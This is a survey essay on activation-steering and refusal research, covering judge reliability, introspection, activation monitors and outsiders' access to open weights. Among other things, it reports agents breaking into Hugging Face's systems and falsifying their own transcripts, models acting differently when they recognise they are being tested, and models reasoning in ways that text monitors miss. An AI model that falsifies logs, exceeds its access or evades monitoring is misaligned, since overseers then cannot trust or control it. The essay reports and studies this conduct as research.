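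Several studies show how to reduce these risks. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do interpretability research on their own, gives its judge three unlabeled answers in shuffled order, one from the unsteered model, one from the agent's intervention and one from a random direction. Gao and colleagues used three judges and took the middle rating. To check the judges, they had two people rate 180 of the answers without knowing the condition, and a third person settled disagreements.

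A high rate of agreement between a judge and another rater can be less impressive than it looks. Bodin and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B to judge models from other families, and compared its verdicts on 45,200 answers to harmful requests with those of a separate classifier. The two agreed 94.9% of the time. But the judge marked only 10.0% of the answers as compliant, and the classifier marked 11.5% as harmful. If each had handed out its labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on

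0.100 × 0.115 + 0.900 × 0.885 ≈ 0.81

of the answers. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that level, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here it was 0.74, which is decent. The same figures imply that the judge passed over nearly three in ten of the answers that the classifier flagged, though either could be the one at fault.

Luo and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with those of three human raters. The judge scored 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect, below the standard they had set in advance, so they used the human ratings for their main conclusion that steering corrected factual errors in DeepSeek's written answers but not in Qwen's. More often, researchers keep the judge and weaken the claim. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) relies on a single judge for its main results and bases its headline claims on how the judge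 ranks answers rather than on its scores.

### What low costs make possible

The student's finished paper would report that one vector shifts an 8-billion-parameter model's choice of letters by 7 points, more than random directions do, and does not measurably affect its written answers. This claim is much duller than the original, but other researchers could rely on it. The computing takes well under a day, but checking the judge takes longer because people have to read a few hundred answers.

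These experiments need so little computing that outsiders could also correct the record quickly. Honnibal criticised the Astra post a day after it appeared. Within a week, Barry had replaced Astra's eight-hour search for which weights to change with a couple of standard optimisation problems that take about a minute each. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights and worked about as well. Zhi Wang and colleagues published their analysis and code about a week later. Syed, who has no institutional affiliation, supplied the missing baselines with training runs of two to nine minutes on one card. Syed also added a half-strength version of the trained edit to Astra's, and the combination scored 62.2%, ten points more than Astra's edit alone. The follow-up work showed that the original claim was overstated but that the edit had some value.

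The low cost of these studies also makes negative results easier to report. A team that had spent a year and a large grant on disabling backdoors would have had strong reasons to find that its method worked. Harabor and colleagues could more easily report, in a ten-minute blog post, that their method mostly didn't work.

Barry and Syed also each worked alone, and single-author papers were among the most heavily AI-written at the workshop. A rule against such papers would have kept out some of the most useful checks. The workshop's chairs don't want to ban AI assistance, which they say helps researchers find bugs and helps those whose first language isn't English. They propose publishing every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names after review, so that people who send in work they haven't read become known for it. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*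 has set a quota instead. Authors who submit only single-author papers may submit two a year, or four if they also review for the journal.

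## Whether findings on small open models hold for the leading closed models

Most of the models in these studies are far smaller than the leading closed models. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, GPT or Gemini, so they have to infer the results from open models and from what the companies publish about their own models.

Studies of open models give some evidence that refusal findings hold across model sizes. Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal direction in every model they tried, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. But leading models also do work unlike that tested in most refusal studies, which use one request and one answer. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as writing in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning behaviours that involve large models, complex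 environments and long chains of thought.

### Steering inside the companies

In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic, including Andy Arditi and Jack Lindsey, introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits. A user supplies a trait's name and description, and a language model writes questions and system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait. The researchers collect answers under both kinds of prompt and take the difference between the average activations. This is the difference-in-means method, but it automates most of the human work. The researchers used it to detect and reduce three traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up) and to flag training data likely to produce them.

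Anthropic could have developed the method on Claude, but the published experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This suggests that the company's researchers consider small open models useful stand-ins for closed ones, though it doesn't show that they are.

Steering experiments on Claude are better evidence. Anthropic has steered Claude Sonnet to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points out that simple activation steering worked better in that work than more complex methods, and uses this to argue for testing interpretability on practical tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos reports the less expected result that strengthening vectors for negative emotions made the model less likely to take destructive actions with its tools.

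These experiments show that adding a vector also changes the behaviour of large commercial models. They provide little evidence on whether the effect is the same size as in open models, because Anthropic studied different behaviours from most of the open-model papers.

### Harm and refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The closest match to the open-model work on refusal is a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers and paired each question with a statement suggesting that the user meant to use the answer to do harm. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statement and 48.1% of them correctly with it.

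Guessing would score 50%. A model that consistently misled harmful users would have scored close to zero, so the result looks more like interference with the model's ability to choose.

The researchers traced the interference using features from a learned dictionary, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. A feature that normally marks the correct answer was still more active on that answer in about 93% of cases, so Haiku usually seemed to represent which answer was right. The failure occurred in the attention heads that normally copy the correct answer forward. A feature for refusing and offering an alternative affected the heads' queries, and features for detecting harm affected the keys. Together, these features lowered the attention scores and left the two answers with similar amounts of attention.

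Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong answer, so that it seemed more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer didn't reliably help.

Several of these results resemble findings from open models. Zhao and colleagues had found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama and Qwen, and Haiku has separate features for them. Haiku's base model scored 100% even with the harmful statements, which fits the view that safety training connects an existing recognition of harm to a new response. The refusal feature also interacted with a feature for medical symptoms, which often come up when users ask for a diagnosis and Claude refers them to a doctor. This hints slightly that different kinds of refusal share a mechanism in Haiku, as Joad and colleagues found in open models.

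The mechanism matches less closely. When Cheng and colleagues steered three small open models toward refusal, freezing the attention patterns made little difference. In Haiku, the refusal feature worked by changing the attention patterns, and steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy just as well. The two results are compatible, because choosing a letter and writing a refusal are different tasks, but Cheng and colleagues' account doesn't extend to this effect of refusal in Haiku.

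Haiku is also a poor substitute for a leading model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as Anthropic's "lightweight production model", and it is now about two years old. Anthropic asked readers to treat the multiple-choice study like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

### Whether larger models resist steering

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, argues that steering itself may fail as models improve. Steering works only within a range of strengths. If it is too weak, the model recovers and carries on as before, and if it is too strong, the model becomes incoherent. If more capable models recover better, that range will narrow and could eventually disappear.

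The author had Claude run a small test on Google's Gemma 3 models. Claude asked them what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). To make the steering vector, Claude completed the sentence "The caracara is a" with "owl" and with "hawk", then subtracted the activations at "hawk" from those at "owl". It added the vector at various strengths and recorded how often the answer contained "owl". It also gave the steered models five simple programming questions to see how much ability they lost.

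The smaller models said "owl" at steering strengths that left much of their programming ability intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Claude then tried a geography question and one about planets on the three smallest models. The range of strengths that produced a wrong answer while leaving the model coherent again narrowed as model size increased.

This evidence is thin. With five programming questions, the test could measure a loss only in steps of 20 points. The first of the three vectors pushed away from "hawk" when it needed to push away from the right answer, "falcon", though the other two did target the right answer. The test also used the simplest form of steering. One commenter recommended steering at more layers, and reported no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters with a different method, which works on the weights.

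In the comments, the author raises the most serious doubt, which is that larger models may store a fact more redundantly, across more layers, so that one vector can't override it. That would make it hard to steer a model into believing false facts, but it would imply nothing about refusal, where the vector triggers a response the model already has. It could also happen without the model noticing anything. The author still worries about evaluation awareness, because steering against it means making a model believe something false. However, a vague suspicion of being tested may be easier to change than a well-known fact, and Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet suggests it can be changed.

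Another commenter suggested that Google might have made its open models harder to steer for safety reasons while leaving its internal models easy to steer. The author thought this unlikely because Google offers Gemma partly for research. But outsiders can't rule it out, and the same uncertainty affects any comparison between a company's open and closed models.

### Whether a model can detect the vector

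A model that can tell when it is being steered might learn to compensate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this ability with concept injection, adding a steering vector for a known concept to a model's activations and then asking whether the model noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best, but the differences between models were complicated and depended on post-training. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

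A yes answer alone is weak evidence that a model has detected an injected concept, because a vector can make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Suppose a model reports an injected thought in 30% of trials with a vector and 5% without one. If the same vector also raises its yes answers to "Is Paris in Spain?" by 25 points, the apparent detection is a bias toward yes. Researchers therefore also require the model to name the concept. *Introspection or entropy?*, which repeats the experiment on 14 open models from five families, counts a success only when the model reports the injection before naming the concept. If the name came first, the model could infer from its own text that something was odd.

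The results on open models conflict. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no effect under the strict criterion in a model about 50 times the size of those in most steering studies. The post also cites work in which large open models detected an anomaly but couldn't identify it.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked about it later. The model denied noticing anything, but its middle layers contained a signal of the injection, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt explained how introspection in a language model might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

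The model's answers also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, and this rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, so the model was well above chance but far from reliable.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't yet establish introspection. They found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to the input text, which suggests that the models detect anomalies in general. This distinction matters less for the future of steering than for philosophy, because a model that detects only that something is wrong might still discount whatever the vector made it write.

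In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of research on introspection in language models for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare. Shiller repeated earlier experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The results were "fairly messy", and these other explanations could account for much of the apparent ability to introspect. Chat models also tend to deny having mental states, which can hide a correct detection.

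The models most likely to be capable of real detection are closed, so nobody outside the companies can test them this way. Open models produce similar behaviour for less interesting reasons, so Shiller concludes that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. That seems right, and it applies equally to claims that leading models resist steering. Outside researchers can't check, for example, whether a trend they find in Gemma continues in Gemini.

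### Natural language autoencoders for open models

Companies can narrow this gap by releasing their research tools in a form that works on open models. The fullest example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. It consists of two language models that begin as copies of the model being studied. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other produces a reconstructed activation ĥ from that text alone. Reinforcement learning then trains the pair to make ĥ as close to h as possible.

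The score is the share of variation that survives the trip through text:

1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation)

Suppose the mean activation is (0, 0), h is (3, 4) and ĥ is (4, 2). The squared distance from h to ĥ is 5, and from h to the mean it is 25, so this activation would score 1 − 5/25 = 0.8. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

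The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the explanation is true. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, the explanation might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

The researchers also used the tool for steering. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that Claude planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activation. This worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were clumsy. The experiment shows that the explanation had captured something Claude used, though only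 partly.

With *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic released code, trained autoencoders, and an interactive version on Neuronpedia for several open models. The trained autoencoders save outsiders the expense of training two language models. Outsiders can now test how often the explanations are false, using open models whose prompts and training they control, but they still can't check a particular claim about what Claude was thinking.

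Anthropic has continued to release such tools. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers and published the code, with a demonstration on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap used an earlier version of the method to help choose neurons in open models. Company researchers and outsiders increasingly work on the same models in this area.

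### Activation monitors in use

Reading activations has found more practical use than changing them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, ahead of a model that reviews the agents' work and further automated investigation.

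The companies have a practical reason to monitor more than their models' text. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A monitor that reads only text will miss more as these trends continue.

Outside investigators usually have only a model's text to work from. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't query the main model involved. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR judged that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successfully falsified passages.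 Activations would have been useful evidence because an agent can't change them by editing a log.

### Results that can carry over and results that can't yet

The methods have the best evidence of working on leading closed models as well as open ones. Researchers have used contrastive vectors, dictionary features and natural language autoencoders on both open models and Claude, with some success on each. OpenAI's use of probes suggests that probes are useful on leading models too, although a company's decision to run a monitor doesn't show how accurate it is.

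Research on both open and closed models supports a few broad patterns, mainly that models represent harm separately from refusal and that a single internal feature can strongly affect withholding. The closed-model evidence for both patterns comes largely from one preliminary study of a small Claude model.

No company seems to have published Arditi and colleagues' two tests on a leading closed model, although running them would take a company little effort. Outsiders therefore don't know whether one direction controls refusal in such a model, how many independent directions contribute, or how large a share of the model's connections a steering vector would use. Effect sizes are even less safe to generalize from open models than the geometric findings, because they already differ a great deal between open models of similar size.

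Some open models are probably better guides to the leading closed models than others. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about written safety rules, as it has done with closed models, so gpt-oss may resemble them more than Llama 2 does. In experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, single directions controlled refusal less cleanly in gpt-oss. If gpt-oss is the better guide, the clean results from 2024 probably overstate how easily a single direction would control refusal in the leading models.

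## Whether open releases changed what outside researchers study

Outside researchers work on small open models largely because those are the ones they can download and run. It is tempting to go further and say that the companies, by releasing chat models, decided what outsiders would study. The argument runs like this:

1. Outsiders can't study a model's internals without its weights.
2. Before mid-2023, few open models reliably refused harmful requests.
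3. Once companies released models that did, papers on refusal and steering used them.
4. The releases therefore moved outside safety research from prompts to internals.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true. Research on model internals might have grown without open releases, and it might have grown without replacing any prompting studies.

### What outsiders do with weights

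Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, read several hundred papers from 2019 to 2024 to see how access affects research. The 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 all prompted the models. Of the 258 papers that needed an open model's weights, about 67% fine-tuned the model and 27% examined its internals.

The researchers left out papers that only prompted an open model, so these figures can't show how often people who download a model study its internals. But they didn't filter the closed-model papers this way, and almost all of that work was prompting. Companies could in principle let outsiders read activations through a paid interface. Miller and colleagues think companies withhold this access partly to protect their intellectual property. So outsiders need the weights mainly because no company sells equivalent access.

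The same study gives a reason to doubt that open chat models were what led outside researchers to work with weights. Among the 100 most-cited papers that mention GPT-2 in the title or abstract, 49 needed its weights, compared with 58 for Llama 2 and 50 for Llama 3. Most of that work was probably fine-tuning, but outsiders were used to working with weights years before Meta released a chat model.

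### Open models that refused before Llama 2

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, September 2023) supports the claim that few open models refused reliably. It reports that several popular models trained to follow instructions were "highly unsafe".

Their main result also makes the claim less important. When they fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA with a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3% of the training examples, the model became substantially safer and lost little ability. With too many such examples, it began to refuse safe prompts that looked unsafe. An outside group that already had LLaMA's weights could therefore have made its own refusing model, and an over-refusing one, quite cheaply.

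Outsiders had come close to reliable refusal with Vicuna, which refused 99% of plain harmful instructions in Zou and colleagues' 2023 experiment. That experiment came after Llama 2, so it doesn't prove that the earliest versions of Vicuna refused as reliably. Still, outsiders probably most needed the release of a strong base model, which they couldn't afford to train. They could also learn little about industry practice from weaknesses in a homemade model, whereas Llama 2 chat let them study weaknesses in safety training that a large company had carried out and published.

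### What researchers used after 2023

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. Since 2023, 53.6% of the papers have used at least one open-weight model, 47.8% have used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and some have used both. The median open model had 8 billion parameters. Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers and Alibaba's Qwen models in 8,788.

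Those are totals over several years, and the order has since changed. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found 157,446 papers across the sciences that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Papers that use a single model family more often apply the model, while papers that use several more often compare models. The table shows the percentage of each kind that used a given family in the first half of 2026.

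| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen | 22.0 | 62.1 |
| Llama | 8.6 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemma | 1.9 | 14.6 |
| gpt-oss | 0.7 | 6.4 |

Qwen has overtaken Llama in both columns. In papers that used several families, Llama's share peaked at 58.7% in 2024. Part of the change is geographical. In papers that used one family, researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, and most of that difference came from Chinese models.

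Neither study counts safety papers separately, so neither shows whether research on refusal followed the same path. Both also count any use of a model, including plain prompting. A researcher may choose an open model only so that others can repeat the experiment later. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of the papers using closed models relied on at least one version that its provider has since deprecated, and about a third relied on one that no longer runs.

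According to RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026), Meta has since moved from the open Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark, which it promised to open but hadn't by early September 2026. This move is a rough test of whether research follows releases. Llama's falling share is consistent with that idea, but good Chinese models would have drawn people away from Llama anyway.

### Other reasons for the growth

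Research on the internals of neural networks is much older than chat models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1980s. In 1991, Elman used PCA to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Zou and colleagues applied the same technique to Llama 2 more than thirty years later. From 2016 to 2019, many researchers trained probes to find out what information about grammar and meaning a network's activations contained. Activation steering began on GPT-2. The methods therefore did not originate with open chat models, though the availability of those models may be why researchers used the methods to study refusal.

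Interest in language models was also rising fast. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five AI conferences. Papers with "language model" in their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT. Almost any topic involving language models would have grown in those years, so a rise in refusal papers after Llama 2's release is weak evidence that Llama 2 caused it.

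Training programmes brought some of the researchers into this work. Arditi and Obeso's project started in one programme and continued in another, with mentors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A newcomer who spends twelve weeks with a mentor is likely to pick up the mentor's taste in problems as well as their methods.

Shared code made the work easier. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library for changing a model's internals and a service that runs such experiments on large models over the internet. In one example, setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value reverses the meaning of the model's output for the prompt "The truth is the". This takes three lines of code with the library, compared with six in standard software. These tools need open models, so they are better seen as adding to the effect of the releases than as a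 rival explanation.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also surveyed 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40% on MMLU, a score that even the smallest Llama 2 model exceeds. Most interpretability researchers were therefore slow to adopt the new models, which the survey paper attributes partly to the engineering that larger models require. The survey covers interpretability in general, but researchers who wanted to study refusal had much less choice of models, because base models don't refuse.

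Well-known researchers also influence what others work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had switched from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on concrete tasks. The team would try simple methods first, such as prompting, steering and probes. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which Nanda said in a talk had performed worse than steering vectors and linear probes for concepts the researcher already knew. The post urges researchers elsewhere to take the same approach.

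Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness did not depend on open weights. Its researchers computed a vector from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour in their tests rose from zero to about 8%. Outside researchers could not have run that experiment, but the result may well encourage them to try steering on the models they can access.

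In the Alignment Forum comments on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a longtime critic of the field complained that one approach had dominated for years and blamed a "genius worship culture". The complaint is harsh, but a few people's preferences probably do explain some of what a small field studies. The 2025 announcement came too late to explain the first wave of refusal papers. Nanda's mentoring of the 2024 study came early enough to have influenced them, but its effect can't be separated from that of the open releases, because the study needed open chat models.

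### Prompting studies continued

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides the most useful count of safety research. The study mainly examines how rarely that research addresses racial harm, but it also records research methods. It used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of papers from ten conferences. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Of the 2,182 total papers, 37.6% analysed a model's internals and 21.4% designed attacks.

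The number of papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580, about when work on Llama 2 would have started to reach conferences. Work prompted by ChatGPT would have arrived around the same time.

Silva found that safety research shifted away from understanding models and towards attacking and constraining them. If open releases had moved the field from prompts to internals, the share of studies aimed at understanding models should have risen instead. The number of interpretability papers still grew, but more slowly than the number of other safety papers. There were 761 interpretability papers over the six years, whereas only 34 safety papers of any kind appeared in 2020.

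The count leaves out workshops and preprints, where a good deal of steering research appears, and it doesn't separate outside researchers from company staff. Some attacks use a model's gradients, so a paper on attacks isn't necessarily a prompting study. Steering is also only part of interpretability. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorts safety papers by strategy and lists 69 on steering and other concept-based methods, 66 on circuits and 119 on automated interpretability.

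Outside researchers still use prompting partly because it is their only way to study the leading models. Examining Llama's activations, for example, can't show how Claude words a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 harmful prompts each and classified how they refused. The set also included small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and some models with their written reasoning switched on and off.

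The evidence suggests that open releases added to what outside researchers studied more than they replaced it. Nobody seems to have published a proper test, which would follow the same outside researchers from before July 2023 to after it and count how many of their safety papers needed a model's weights.

### The models and prompts that stayed in use

The releases had a clearer effect on which models and prompts researchers use, and those early choices have lasted. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and their harmless ones from Alpaca. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (June 2026) used all four collections, and *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (October 2026) used them along with a few other sets of harmful requests.

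Researchers have also kept using some older models and datasets. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* appeared two years after Llama 2. *Angular Steering* (October 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, both from 2024. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (June 2026) apparently used the same two models, judging by the licences it cites. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026) took 26 of its multiple-choice datasets from the Anthropic collection that Rimsky and colleagues used in 2023.

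Researchers also reuse published vectors. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) compares its method with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues published for Gemma 2B. The researchers reused that direction because they thought searching every layer and token position to find it again would take too much computation.

Researchers can have good reasons to stay with an old model. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studies Gemma 2 9B, so it could build directly on Joad and colleagues' earlier finding that different refusal directions in that model mostly change the way it refuses. If the researchers had chosen a new model, any disagreement with the earlier work might have come from the change of model. When they added a direction computed from harmful and ordinary prompts, the rate of content-safety vocabulary in the model's answers to questions about itself rose from 2.55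 to 10.37 words per 100 tokens. With random directions, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16.

Reusing prompts is riskier, because AdvBench and Alpaca differ in more than harmfulness. Ten papers that use the same collections can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent results.

The prompts may prove harder to replace than the models. Adding another model takes a researcher little extra work, but changing the prompts makes all earlier results harder to compare with new ones. *Component and Dimension Sparsity* tested Gemma 2 2B alongside newer models from Alibaba, Microsoft and Mistral, but still took its harmless prompts from Alpaca.

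### Which questions this favours

Small open chat models are very well suited to studying refusal. The test prompts already exist, each experiment needs one request and one answer, and researchers know to look at the last few tokens before the answer starts. The experiments in *Signatures of Steerability* used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and all ran on a single data-centre processor.

Long tasks are much less convenient. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number, saving one activation per layer takes

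32 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 262,000 bytes

for every token. A request of 100 tokens needs about 26 megabytes. An agent that works through 100,000 tokens of instructions, reasoning and tool output needs about 26 gigabytes, and a researcher would want hundreds of such runs.

Analyzing an agent's run is harder than storing the data from it. An agent that drops part of its task without saying so may have decided to at any of thousands of tokens, perhaps because of something a tool returned. Two runs that begin identically may also take different actions within a few steps, so the researcher has no matching tokens to subtract. Google DeepMind lists repeated sampling, multi-turn conversations and tool use among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still seems far from possible.

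This research rarely uses very large models, even when their weights are free. Researchers can use published weights without asking permission, but they still need enough hardware to run the model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so loading it requires at least eleven 80-gigabyte processors. Dong and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how unevenly institutions use models of different sizes. The index is 0 if all institutions have equal shares and approaches 1 if one institution has everything. In 2026 it was 0.90 for open models above 70 billion parameters and no more than 0.83 for those of 10 billion or fewer.

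Silva's count has similar gaps. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 19 are mainly about systems of several interacting models, 14 about scheming and deception, and 2 about control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its operators. The true numbers are higher, since much of this work appears in preprints and company reports. The releases only partly explain these gaps. Until recently, the models that outsiders could download rarely worked on their own for long or schemed in any interesting way, so outsiders had little to study.

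Researchers can partly get around this by training an open model to show the behaviour they want to study. Google DeepMind cites work in which researchers fine-tuned open models on invented documents so that outsiders could study evaluation awareness in them. A behaviour planted this way may not work like one that arises in ordinary training.

Weights without training data also aren't enough to show where a behaviour comes from. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that answering such questions can also require versions of the model saved partway through training. Researchers studying how training produces a refusal direction would do better with a less popular model such as OLMo, whose training data are open.
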